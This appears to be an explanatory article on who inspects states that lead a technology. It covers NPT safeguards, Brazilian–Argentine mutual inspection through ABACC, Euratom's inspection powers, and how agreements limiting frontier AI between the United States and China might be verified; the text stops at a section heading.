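# Inspection of Leading Technology States by Rivals, Rotating Teams and Excluded States

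## Who inspects the states that lead a technology, and who else could?

International inspectors enter a state to check that it is keeping an agreement. They may work for another government or for an organisation set up by several governments, and they may examine reactors, chemical plants, missile bases or records. Since the 1960s, most of this work has gone into checking states that lack a dangerous technology and have promised not to acquire it. Leading states, meaning those that already hold the technology an agreement restricts, have opened their own sites less often, usually on terms they wrote themselves or negotiated with one another. The question of who could inspect them has come up again with artificial intelligence, because an agreement to limit the most powerful AI systems would bind the United States and China first.

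The clearest case of unequal inspection is the 1968 *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text published by UNODA, the United Nations disarmament office). It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every other member must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the accounting, seals, cameras and inspections that show whether anyone has diverted such material to weapons, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna carries them out. The five nuclear-weapon states have no such duty, though all of them let the IAEA into some civil sites under voluntary offer agreements. *Legally bound*, a 2022 IAEA article by Liou, counts 186 non-nuclear-weapon states and five nuclear-weapon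 states in the treaty. The five promise, among other things, not to give nuclear weapons to anyone else and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, but the treaty appoints no inspector to check either promise.

This makes some sense, because safeguards are meant to detect material diverted from civil use to weapons, and there is little point in looking for that in a state that may keep its weapons. But the reasoning no longer holds once an agreement limits what the leading states themselves may build, because someone then has to inspect them.

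### Four possible inspectors

A rival could inspect a leading state. In mutual inspection, two or more states send inspectors to each other's sites on equal terms, as Brazil and Argentina have done since the early 1990s. The two had competed in nuclear technology, but in 1991 they agreed to use it only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency to account for their nuclear material. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists that agreement and a second one, from December 1991, that brought in the IAEA as well.

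A rotating national team draws its members, in turn or by lot, from a list of inspectors that many states supply. The closest precedent is in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans those weapons. When one member state accuses another, the Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* requires the head of the treaty organisation to pick a team from a special list, which must be long enough to allow rotation and draw on as wide a spread of countries as possible. No national of the accusing or the accused state may serve. The precedent is only partial because everyone on the list already works as an inspector for the organisation.

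A supranational inspectorate works for a common institution that has its own legal powers inside its member states. The standard example is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community. The European Commission employs its inspectors, who check civil nuclear material across the European Union, including in nuclear-armed France.

The remaining candidates are the excluded states, which an agreement bars from developing the technology or keeps from doing so in practice. In outsider inspection, their nationals inspect the states that have the technology. Norway, which has no nuclear weapons, and the United Kingdom, which has them, have rehearsed this with a mock weapon to work out how Norwegian inspectors might confirm that the British had dismantled a real one.

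Real inspection bodies do not always fit one category. The IAEA has a permanent staff from many countries, most of them without nuclear weapons, but it enters each state under an agreement with that state. The inspected state also has some say in who inspects it. According to the IAEA, its board approves an inspector, the agency proposes that person to each state concerned, and the appointment takes effect in a state only if that state agrees.

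### The steps of an inspection

An inspection has five steps, whoever carries it out: declaration, access, measurement, report and response. In the declaration, the state lists what it has and where. A non-nuclear state under IAEA safeguards must submit a first report on all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect, and then report every change in its stocks. Inspectors can then check whether a particular store holds what the state declared, which is far easier than working out whether a whole country is cheating. However, the state may leave sites out of its declaration. In 1991 inspectors found that Iraq had built a hidden nuclear programme alongside its declared one, and the IAEA afterwards sought wider powers to look for undeclared activity.

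Access is the right to go in. For routine visits the IAEA gives at least 24 hours' notice at plants with plutonium or with uranium enriched above 5 per cent, and a week's notice elsewhere, and inspectors may go only to points agreed in advance. Measurement follows. They read the records, test the operator's instruments, weigh and analyse material, and fix seals and cameras that keep watch after they leave. They rarely measure everything. The IAEA gives a formula for how many items to check in a store:

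n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

Here N is the number of items in the store, β is the highest chance of missing a diversion that the inspectors will accept, and D is the number of items a cheat would have to empty to get as much material as he needs. The fewer items he must empty, the more the inspectors must check. With 100 identical containers and a 10 per cent chance of a miss, they must check 21 if he has to empty ten, and 90 if he has to empty only one.

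Treaties tend to separate the inspectors' report from governments' response to it, so inspectors establish the facts and a political body decides whether they amount to a breach. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, the final report on an accusation goes to every member state and must assess how much access the host gave. The convention's Executive Council, a committee of member states, then judges whether the host broke the rules and whether the accuser abused the right to request an inspection.

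An unannounced inspection is a visit to a declared site made with little or no notice to the operator, though the IAEA uses the term only for visits with no notice. A challenge inspection is one that a state demands at any site, declared or not, where it suspects another state of a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one anywhere on another member's territory. The host may get only 12 hours' notice before the team reaches the border, and the Executive Council can stop the visit only by a three-quarters vote in which neither state takes part. The accusing state may propose an observer to accompany the team. The host can refuse the observer, but the refusal is recorded in the inspection report.

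This right is very strong on paper, but the detailed rules weaken it. The host has up to 108 hours after the team arrives at the border to let it into the site, so five days can pass between the notice and the team's entry. Monitoring of vehicles leaving the site must begin within 12 hours of the team's arrival, which helps if the evidence is too heavy to move without a vehicle. No state used the right in the convention's first quarter-century, so nobody knows how well the procedure would work in a real dispute between large powers.

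Once inside, the inspectors usually work under managed access, a set of rules that lets the host hide sensitive items while still answering the inspectors' question. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to remove papers from offices, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit chemical analysis to checking whether certain listed substances are present. The host may also ask the team to choose a set number of buildings at random instead of seeing them all. In return, the host must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that what it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected breach. For instance, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

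### Secrecy, security and intrusiveness

States object to inspection for several reasons that are easy to confuse. One is that inspectors may learn secrets, such as a company's process or the design of a machine. Negotiators have dealt with this problem at uranium enrichment plants, where the centrifuge halls contain the valuable technology and are also where a cheat would make weapons-grade uranium. The IAEA therefore has a special routine for plants that declare enrichment of 5 per cent or less. Its inspectors can enter the halls at short notice, but once inside they keep to agreed activities, such as looking, measuring radiation, taking samples and checking seals.

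The security risk of an inspection is the harm an enemy could do with what it reveals. A site plan showing the power supply and guard posts may be worth nothing to a commercial competitor but very useful to a saboteur or someone choosing missile targets.

Intrusiveness means disruption and loss of control over one's own site, and it can be partly measured in person-days of inspection. IAEA rules cap routine inspection of a reactor at 50 person-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the annual cap is 30 × √L person-days, where L is the plant's stock or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger, and the cap never falls below 450. A plant with 2,500 kilograms could therefore receive up to 1,500 person-days a year, or about four inspectors every day. The NPT requires that safeguards avoid hampering a member's economic or technological development.

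Reducing one of these burdens can increase another. Logging off the computers protects secrets but stops the day's work. A permanent camera reduces the number of visits but creates a recording that somebody could steal. The burdens also depend on who inspects. A rival is best able to exploit what it sees. A rotating team spreads the knowledge to more people each time its members change, and a supranational inspectorate requires the host to give up the most control. Using inspectors from excluded states is difficult partly for legal reasons, because Article I of the NPT forbids the nuclear-weapon states to help non-nuclear-weapon states make a bomb in any way. An inspector from a non-nuclear-weapon state therefore must not learn how a warhead works while visiting a warhead plant.

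### What there is to inspect in frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. Developers make them in training runs, which use many thousands of specialised chips in one or more data centres to process large amounts of data for weeks or months. The amount of processing, known as compute, roughly indicates how powerful the model will be. Training produces a set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Before release, the developer or an outside body may test whether the model can help with things like cyberattacks or biological weapons.

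Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described several measures an inspector might check: a registry that gives each advanced chip an identity, with random audits to confirm its location; usage reports from large data centres, backed by visits; notice to the government before a large training run; protection of model weights against theft; and independent tests before release. Belfield described 10^26 arithmetic operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run, about five times the figure the paper gives for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The case for starting with hardware is that few companies make it. By Belfield's count, many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three suppliers worldwide, compared with 6 to 59 for export-controlled nuclear goods. Belfield also acknowledged that the scheme would be undermined if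 developers learned to get the same results from much less compute, or to spread a training run over many small sites, because counting chips in large data centres would then reveal much less.

The sampling formula shows why weights are harder to inspect than chips. A smuggler has to move a great many chips to matter, but a single copy of the weights is the whole model, and it can be sent over a network without passing the inspectors at the gate. Some of the proposed remedies avoid showing the inspector anything sensitive. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes cryptographic methods that let one party run agreed code on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the same point about proofs that reveal nothing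 about a model's weights. Such methods could protect many secrets, but they work only on declared computers, and Iraq never declared its hidden programme. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by American, Chinese and other researchers, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) say the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need further testing.

In late 2026 the leading states are the United States and China. The American companies Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and Chinese developers are a short way behind. Chan (2026), in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, described a Chinese effort that covers the whole field, starting with chips and computing infrastructure. The United States has most of the computing power and little wish to share control of it. UNA Boulder's *Guterres Wants to Govern AI* (2026), a commentary by a local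 United Nations association, quotes the US government's rejection of "centralized control and global governance of AI".

No treaty gives anyone a right to inspect AI developers in the United States or China. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). A day later he told the Security Council that states should agree on common methods to evaluate and verify those risks, as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported. In September, top executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. Washington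 and Beijing have agreed to hold talks on AI safety.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, propose an agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban some kinds of research. Verification is central to their proposal because the parties do not trust each other. Until governments sign such an agreement, foreign inspectors can enter an American or Chinese AI data centre only if the host invites them.

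## How do Brazil and Argentina inspect each other's nuclear sites?

Argentine inspectors check Brazil's nuclear sites, and Brazilian inspectors check Argentina's. They work for the Brazilian–Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), which the two governments created in 1991. It is still the only agency through which two states inspect each other's nuclear material. The two countries were rivals with secret enrichment programmes, and their inspectors have worked in each other's plants for more than 30 years, including on a naval base. But neither country has ever had nuclear weapons, so the case cannot show how to inspect a state that has them.

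### From rivalry to a joint agency

In the 1970s military governments ruled both countries. Each was suspicious of the other's nuclear plans, and they were quarrelling over dams on the Paraná river. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), an archival history of ABACC, quotes a handwritten 1974 note by Brazil's President Geisel that ruled out nuclear cooperation with Argentina until the two countries had resolved such disputes. In 1977 an American congressman, Paul Findley, suggested that they inspect each other. Argentine officials liked the idea, but the Brazilians dismissed it as one citizen's private initiative.

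The dam dispute ended in 1979, and in 1980 the two military presidents signed an agreement to cooperate on peaceful nuclear energy. At first the two countries applied only its parts on safety and radiation protection, according to *Afternoon Session*, a talk Marco Marzo gave to an Israeli audience after ABACC's first four years. Marzo, a Brazilian safeguards expert, had helped design the inspection system and was then one of ABACC's two planning and evaluation officers. Much of what outsiders know about how the agency worked in its early years comes from this talk.

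Relations between Brazil and Argentina improved in the 1980s for reasons mostly unrelated to inspection. Brazil quietly helped Argentina during the 1982 war with Britain over the Falkland (Malvinas) Islands, and afterward Brazil's and Argentina's armed forces planned more for threats from outside the region. Civilian governments took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. Argentina also told Brazil in writing in 1983 that it had learned to enrich uranium, and Brazil did the same for Argentina in 1987.

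Argentina's new president, Raúl Alfonsín, proposed a system of bilateral control in 1985. He wanted to convince other countries, without joining the NPT, that the Argentine programme was peaceful. Both governments considered the treaty unfair. In 1987 a Brazilian delegation visited the Argentine enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and in 1988 an Argentine delegation that included enrichment experts visited the Brazilian plant at Iperó. The presidents went too. These were courtesy visits with no agreed measurements, and Brazil's President Sarney could not go much further because of opposition in his armed forces.

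Formal inspection came only under the next two presidents, Fernando Collor in Brazil and Carlos Menem in Argentina. From July 1990, technical staff from both countries wrote common rules for accounting for nuclear material. They assumed that each country's nuclear commission would inspect the other country. In November the presidents surprised them by asking for a separate organisation to do the inspecting. According to the archival history, the presidents wanted a joint agency to handle problems first, because anything wrong that one country's commission found in the other could turn into a direct conflict between the two governments.

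The two governments kept their national commissions and placed ABACC above them. They did not want to go as far as Euratom, which West German diplomats had proposed as a model in 1974 and Argentina had suggested again in 1986. Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer, compared ABACC to cotton packed between two crystals. The agency was meant to protect the two countries from the IAEA as well as from each other, since Brazilians worried that international inspectors might commit industrial espionage.

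In January 1991 the two countries exchanged lists of their nuclear sites and stocks and began trial inspections. They signed the Bilateral Agreement in July, and it took effect in December. That month they also signed a four-party agreement with ABACC and the IAEA, under which both agencies inspect all nuclear material in both countries. Brazil's Congress took two years to approve the four-party agreement, which came into force in March 1994. Marzo thought the delay useful because it gave ABACC time to learn its job before the IAEA arrived.

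### Who does the inspecting

Brazil and Argentina promised to use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, but they defined the phrase to rule out nuclear explosives while allowing other military uses, such as powering submarines. Their joint agency, ABACC, therefore inspects military sites as well as civilian ones, while NPT safeguards cover only peaceful activities.

A commission of two people from each country oversees the agency. In the 1990s each government sent the head of its nuclear authority and a foreign ministry official, and *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) describes much the same arrangement three decades later. A small permanent secretariat works under the commission. An Argentine heads it one year and a Brazilian the next, with the other country's senior officer as deputy. Each technical department also has one officer from each country.

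ABACC sends inspectors from each country to sites in the other. The inspectors, about 35 from each country when Marzo spoke, have regular jobs in reactors, fuel factories, enrichment plants and safeguards offices, and work for ABACC only when it needs them. The governments suggest names, the commission approves a list, and the secretariat chooses a team from that list for each inspection.

An inspection team normally has two people. One is a safeguards expert who concentrates on records and measurements. The other knows how that type of plant works and looks for undeclared changes to its design. At a fuel factory, for instance, the second inspector would be someone who makes nuclear fuel in their own country. ABACC's Argentine planning director told the historian Dunlap in 2014 that this expertise gives its teams an advantage over IAEA inspectors, who may not know a particular technology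 in detail. The same expertise would also help an inspector copy what they saw. That risk was perhaps smaller here because the two countries had chosen different enrichment methods, centrifuges in Brazil and gaseous diffusion in Argentina.

ABACC has no laboratories of its own. It sends samples taken in Brazil to Argentine laboratories and samples taken in Argentina to Brazilian ones, so the inspected state never analyses its own material. Marzo described this as complicated and expensive because moving nuclear samples around South America is difficult. ABACC also uses fixed criteria to decide how often to visit each site, such as the amount and type of material, the site's strategic importance and the quality of the operator's measurements. Marzo preferred this to the IAEA's practice, which he thought gave the IAEA too much discretion over the number of inspections.

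The inspectors' own governments pay their salaries, while ABACC pays their travel and a daily allowance. In an international organisation, this would raise doubts about an inspector's loyalty, but national loyalty helps here because an Argentine inspecting Brazil has a strong reason to find a Brazilian bomb programme. Marzo said the inspectors were proud to represent their countries and knew that their own country would suffer if they missed something. The incentive would disappear if the two governments cheated together.

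Marzo's figures show how quickly the work grew:

| Year | Inspections | Person-days at the sites | Total days worked by inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 11 | 28 | 114 |
| 1993 | 35 | 106 | 373 |
| 1994 | 186 | 562 | 1,506 |
| 1995 | 144 | 683 | 1,489 |

The jump in 1994 came when the four-party agreement took effect and inspectors had to verify the first full declarations. Of that year's 186 inspections, 73 were checks of plant designs. The last column includes preparation and report-writing at headquarters. In 1992 the inspectors worked about four days in total for every day on site, and by 1995 just over two.

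By its own count, ABACC had carried out 1,000 inspections by 2000, 2,000 by 2009 and 3,000 by 2018. Marzo (2025), in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards*, a speech at a United Nations meeting in April 2025, gives the latest total as more than 3,500, of which more than 350 were unannounced. In 2020, despite the pandemic, inspectors carried out 114 inspections and made 70 further visits to check plant designs. According to Dunlap, this work took 889 inspector-days. IAEA inspectors spent about 14,000 days in the field worldwide in 2023, so Brazil and Argentina are inspected heavily for two countries without nuclear weapons.

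The inspection system costs little by military standards. ABACC's annual budget was $3.5 million in the mid-1990s, excluding inspectors' salaries, and Dunlap put it at about $5 million in 2022, split equally between the two governments. The US Department of Energy helped train the inspectors and gave $400,000 for cameras and other surveillance equipment. Marzo considered such equipment the agency's weak point.

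### An unannounced visit to a naval base

Brazil's first centrifuge enrichment plant is at Iperó, on a navy site about 100 kilometres from São Paulo. ABACC began unannounced inspections there at the start of 1995. Unannounced inspections are harder on a military base than at a civilian plant because inspectors have to go through a military chain of command and other secret installations are nearby.

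Marzo said that his Argentine colleague, Biaggio, would tell him of a plan to inspect the plant within the next four weeks. Biaggio would then choose the date and organise the visit, and Marzo, as a Brazilian, would hear nothing more until it was over. The roles would be reversed for an unannounced visit in Argentina, but none had yet taken place because the Argentine enrichment plant was closed for rebuilding.

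ABACC sent one Argentine inspector and one Argentine staff member to the naval plant. Argentines need no visa to enter Brazil, so the agency did not have to reveal the plan by applying to the Brazilian government. The team flew from Buenos Aires to Rio, spent half a day preparing at headquarters, flew to São Paulo and drove for about an hour. At the gate they announced an inspection and showed their passports, which the operator checked against a list of people authorised to make such visits.

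The operator could then delay the team for two hours at most. An inspector from Brazil's nuclear commission joined the visit if he arrived in time; otherwise the team went in without him. The plant had two hours' warning of an operation that took ABACC about three days.

The secrecy was incomplete, since Marzo knew that an inspection would come within a month and had only promised to keep quiet. That is a weakness if the planning officer is loyal to his government first. Still, an operator who learned the month but not the day would have to hide any illegal work for four weeks. The procedure also applied only to a declared plant, which, as a member of Marzo's audience pointed out, made it different from a challenge inspection.

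ABACC sometimes got into places it had no clear right to enter. Argentina had no duty to report on a large plant near Buenos Aires for extracting plutonium from used fuel, because it had stopped building the plant and the site held no nuclear material. ABACC asked to see it anyway, and its inspectors found that work had stopped and that parts of the plant had already been dismantled. Marzo thought this kind of access was much easier to get between two neighbours than through an international agency. He admitted that he could not name an article giving ABACC the right to follow up a press report, for example, and that he did not know what would happen if relations soured.

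### When an operator refused

Marzo also told his audience about an operator who refused to give inspectors information that would explain an anomaly they had found. The inspectors returned to headquarters and reported that they could draw no conclusion about the nuclear material at the site. Marzo did not name the plant, the country or the date.

The evaluation officers told ABACC's Secretary, who sent a fax to all four members of the commission. One of them worked in the foreign ministry of the country concerned and told the foreign minister, who told the president. The president ordered the people responsible to hand over the information. ABACC had it within a week of the refusal and could complete the inspection.

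Marzo said that in the IAEA's system, such a problem would go to a Board of Governors that might meet three months later, and a solution could take years. ABACC was faster because its commission included people who could reach a president in a day or two. The case does not prove that ABACC could force a government to comply, since the president wanted the inspection to succeed. If he had been protecting the operator, the other country would have learned within days, through the same chain of messages, that something was wrong. That warning would have been useful, but the other government would still have had to decide how to respond.

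Marzo was also describing his own agency, which is a reason to treat this story with caution. He said he had never felt pressure from either government over his work, and he pointed out that ABACC paid its officers about twice the usual salary, partly to keep them independent.

### The IAEA as a second inspector

When Brazil and Argentina began working more closely together in the 1980s, some American and European observers feared that they would build a bomb together. Mutual inspection cannot rule that out, because both countries would be hiding the same project. IAEA inspectors could rule out a joint project at least at declared sites, because the agency reports to many other governments.

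Under the four-party agreement, the IAEA and ABACC must reach their own conclusions and also avoid duplicating each other's work, and these two duties conflict. In the early years Marzo saw five or six inspectors crowd into a tiny laboratory that held only a few kilograms of material. The IAEA's inspectors brought radiation instruments from Vienna and refused to use ABACC's until their own broke down. Both agencies put their own seals on the same containers.

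Marzo's 2025 speech describes how ABACC and the IAEA now share equipment, and the two agencies carry out most unannounced and routine inspections together. ABACC's web page *Our Work* mentions software for joint audits and training for inspectors from both agencies at Brazil's enrichment plants. But Marzo complained in 2025 that the IAEA had never properly worked out how to use a regional agency's findings in its own evaluations. By his figures, about 37 per cent of the IAEA's safeguards spending in 2023 went on states that ABACC or Euratom already inspects. Part of that spending pays for an independent second check, and nobody has shown how much of it the IAEA could save without weakening its conclusions.

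### Hidden centrifuges at Resende

The limits of Brazil's openness became clear in 2004 at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro. A state-owned company was preparing to open a commercial enrichment plant there, using centrifuges designed by the navy. The IAEA wanted its inspectors to see everything in the centrifuge halls. Brazil wanted to cover the machines, saying that their design, which used two magnetic bearings instead of one, was a valuable commercial secret.

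According to Squassoni and Fite's 2005 article *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil's stated worry was reportedly that two hours, the time ABACC's unannounced visits allowed, would be too short to hide the sensitive parts before foreign inspectors came in. Rumours also spread that Brazil had secretly acquired a German or Pakistani design and did not want inspectors to recognise it. Some observers estimated that the plant could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil strongly denied.

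In April 2004 Brazil barred IAEA inspectors from seeing much of the plant. The inspectors returned on 19 October and saw pipes and valves but not the other parts of the centrifuges, as the Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* reported. After another visit in November, Brazil and the IAEA reached an agreement in principle. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, said it would allow credible inspections while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets.

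Under the compromise, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the plant's first section, which had four cascades (groups of linked centrifuges). For later sections it had to redesign the casings, presumably so that the machines themselves would hide the bearings. The IAEA added seals and surveillance at the points where uranium gas entered and left the cascades. If inspectors know how much uranium goes in and what comes out, they have less need to see how each machine works. Seeing the pipes also helps, because they show how the operator has connected the centrifuges.

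The covers let an inspector check what happens to the uranium without learning how to build the centrifuge. The idea is similar to the one behind the information barriers that weapon states have developed for secret objects, though the covers were much cruder. The method works only if there is no hidden route in or out of the covered area, and inspectors must have seen enough of the pipework to be sure of that.

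A separate restriction concerned the factories that make centrifuges. Marzo had predicted in the 1990s that both countries would refuse to let the IAEA visit these factories because they would never contain nuclear material. Refusing visits protects the centrifuge design, but makes it harder to find out how many centrifuges exist and whether all of them have gone to declared plants.

### Fuel for a submarine

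Brazil's navy wants a submarine that runs on nuclear power and carries conventional weapons. The NPT does not forbid this, but inspectors would have to account for uranium inside a secret reactor on a warship that may be at sea.

Article 13 of the four-party agreement lets Brazil or Argentina use nuclear material in submarines and prototype reactors, under special procedures that the state must agree with the IAEA. The procedures apply only while the material is used for propulsion, and the state must promise not to put it into weapons. In a working paper for the 2022 NPT review conference, Brazil (2022) said that its submarine reactor would use low-enriched uranium, which is unsuitable for a bomb without further enrichment. Under Brazil's plan, ABACC would keep a record of the quantity and composition of all the uranium in the programme, and used fuel would return to ordinary safeguards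 once it reached long-term storage.

The IAEA Director General's report *Propulsion nucléaire navale* (2024) describes the negotiations. Brazil announced in December 2021 that it wanted an arrangement under Article 13 and sent a proposal in May 2022. It then listed the facilities involved and the information it considered classified. In October and November 2022, the IAEA visited the sites and offered its own outline of how to verify the fuel. ABACC took part in four more meetings between May 2023 and November 2024.

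Inspectors have meanwhile begun checking the design of a prototype reactor on land. The two agencies and Brazil worked out a procedure for checking it as construction advances without exposing sensitive details, and they tried it in September 2024. *Brazil takes another step towards building a nuclear-powered submarine*, an article in the Brazilian science magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, reports that assembly of the section that will hold the reactor is well advanced. Article 13 covers both the prototype and the submarine, and the prototype will need an agreed procedure first.

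Japan's mission in Vienna said in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion (Brazil)* (2025) that the talks had sped up by 19 November 2025 but were still going on. Any arrangement will go to the IAEA's Board of Governors. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's mission in Vienna supported that step but opposed any parallel process outside the IAEA's secretariat, because it thought such a process would bring political pressure into technical work.

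Brazil's government showed no sign in 2026 of giving up its nuclear submarine project. President Lula visited the navy's nuclear centre at Iperó in August and defended uranium enrichment for peaceful purposes, according to RTP's *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos* (2026). But the project is short of money. Petrov's *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short* (2026) reports that the submarine is now due in 2038, 13 years late, and that the navy says it needs another $194 million a year. The negotiators therefore have more time than they expected to settle how to inspect the submarine itself.

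### Does mutual inspection help the two countries avoid stricter checks?

Critics of the system point to the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared nuclear activity. Squassoni and Fite noted in 2005 that Brazil, Argentina and ABACC had not signed one. A Brazilian diplomat had told a trade journal that the extra measures were unnecessary for an open democracy with a good record. In its 2025 statement, Japan still urged all states to accept the protocol as the current standard.

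Brazil replies that signing the IAEA's Additional Protocol is a voluntary, sovereign decision and that the IAEA and ABACC both already inspect Brazil and Argentina. It says the two are among the most inspected countries in the world and that its navy's nuclear sites are the only military facilities anywhere under IAEA safeguards. An older argument is about fairness. Brazil joined the NPT in 1998 on the understanding that it would take on no further safeguards duties, and many Brazilians see the treaty as protecting the advantages of countries that already have nuclear weapons.

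The reply is strong on declared sites but weaker on hidden ones. Brazil cites the IAEA's yearly finding of no sign of diversion, but that finding refers to declared nuclear material. Sending a second team of inspectors to the same plants reveals little about an undeclared plant. There is some historical basis for concern about hidden work. In 2005 former President Sarney confirmed that the Brazilian military had once sought nuclear weapons, and a former head of the country's atomic agency claimed that the work continued after President Collor ended the programme, which the government denied.

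Marzo answered the problem of hidden sites differently, arguing that nuclear experts would very probably notice if some of their colleagues ran a secret plant. So few people in Brazil and Argentina knew how to enrich uranium or separate plutonium that they all knew one another, and almost all of them worked with ABACC as advisers or inspectors. A group of enrichment specialists from both countries met about every six months. His argument is plausible for a community of this size, but outsiders cannot check it, and the experts' familiarity with one another gives no protection if they keep a secret together.

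ABACC probably made it easier for both governments to refuse the protocol by giving them something to offer instead. There is less evidence that they would have signed without ABACC. Brazil had objected to extra duties before the Resende dispute, and had made those objections part of its terms for joining the NPT.

### Could other rivals copy it?

ABACC's planning directors told Dunlap that two countries founding such an agency need compatible technical systems, political and military confidence in each other, and a willingness to accept strict inspections. In South America, engineers on both sides had known each other for years, and trust spread from them to the politicians. Elected governments then gave the policy its legal form. Generals signed the 1980 agreement, so the first contacts did not require democracy, but civilian authority mattered later, when inspectors had to enter a naval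 base or a president had to overrule an operator.

The two countries also had roughly equal nuclear programmes. Each had a small enrichment programme and several research sites, so each had facilities to open to inspection and could learn from inspecting the other's. In the mid-1990s, Brazil had 30 sites under ABACC's safeguards and Argentina had 37. Neither country had nuclear warheads, so ABACC could ask for an account of all nuclear material in both. Two nuclear-armed states could not give each other such an account without revealing how much material they had put into weapons.

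Dunlap thought the model would not suit the two Koreas, or Israel and Iran, because only one side in each pair has nuclear weapons. He suggested it might suit India and Pakistan better, since both have them, though tensions between them remain high. The Brazilian director thought parts of the system could work even in the Middle East, while his Argentine colleague doubted it would take hold anywhere else.

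Brazil and Argentina had built trust before official inspections began, which is a reason to be cautious about copying their system to cure distrust elsewhere. By the time the first official inspector arrived, the dam dispute was over, the armies had stopped planning mainly against each other, and the presidents had toured the secret plants. ABACC may well have sustained that trust by giving each side regular evidence about the other, but it has not had to work between governments that expected to fight.

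## What do inspectors see in nuclear-armed states that accept them on civil sites?

States with nuclear weapons have divided their nuclear industries into civil and military parts and admit inspectors only to the civil part, whereas Brazil and Argentina open all their nuclear material to inspection. European Commission inspectors check civil plants in France, and did the same in Britain until the end of 2020. The IAEA also visits a few civil sites in each of the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The Commission's inspectors have much stronger powers than the IAEA's, but neither group sees the weapons.

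### Why six states handed over their safeguards

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom treaty in March 1957, 11 years before the NPT. They were short of energy and wanted to build nuclear industries quickly. The United States was then the world's largest supplier of nuclear material, and it would sell only if buyers kept the material in civil use and could trace it. A common inspectorate met that condition for all six states. It was also expected to keep West Germany from building a bomb, as Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the Commission, explains in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026).

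Euratom's six founding members went further than Brazil and Argentina later did by transferring their powers over safeguards to the European Commission. In 1978 the European Court of Justice confirmed that safeguards were no longer a matter of national sovereignty. Plant operators must report to the Commission, and their governments have no right to intervene. The Community also nominally owns the fissile material that its members produce or import, although the holders may use it without limit.

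The Euratom Treaty does not ban nuclear weapons. Article 77 requires the Commission to check that nobody diverts material from the use its holder has declared, and that the Community meets its safeguards commitments to suppliers and international organisations. Article 84 forbids discrimination based on the material's intended use. The same rules therefore apply to civil plants in France and Belgium, although of the two, the NPT requires safeguards only in Belgium.

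### What the Commission's inspectors can demand

Anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear installation must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission under Article 78. The Commission must also approve the chemical process a plant uses to treat used fuel. The IAEA has no comparable power to authorise what an operator does. Article 79 also requires records of all nuclear material, including material in transit.

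Under Article 81, the Commission must consult a state before an inspector's first visit, but that consultation covers all of the inspector's later visits. Once inspectors show their credentials, they have access at all times to all places and data, and to everyone who works with the safeguarded material or equipment, as far as the inspection requires. The state may send officials with them, but those officials must not delay or obstruct the work.

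If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission must ask the President of the Court of Justice to order it, and the President must decide within three days. An operator could move a small quantity of material in that time, but only after alerting the Commission that something was wrong. When a state itself breaks the rules, Article 82 lets the Commission set a deadline and then go straight to the Court, without the exchange of arguments that normally comes first in EU law. The IAEA has no such court. Its agreements provide for arbitration panels, but nobody has ever brought a case to one.

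The treaty does not require advance notice, but the Commission announces most inspections because diverting material from an installation such as a power reactor is technically difficult. It made 82 visits in 2020 and 62 in 2021 with either no notice or at most 48 hours' notice.

On site, the inspectors use the usual safeguards tools, such as seals and cameras. The UK government's *Nuclear Safeguards Bill Fact Sheet* (2018) also describes software that matches declared shipments with declared receipts across the EU, a task that is easier for one institution than for 27 national ones. But these checks concern declared material. According to Mildenstein, Euratom does not routinely use methods, such as environmental sampling, that might reveal an undeclared plant.

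The Commission can punish an operator directly under Article 83. In order of severity, the sanctions are:

- a warning;
- the loss of special benefits such as financial or technical help;
- up to four months under administrators whom the Commission and the state choose together;
- the withdrawal of some or all of the operator's nuclear material.

An appeal suspends any of these sanctions unless the Court orders immediate enforcement.

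### A forgotten pallet in Lingen

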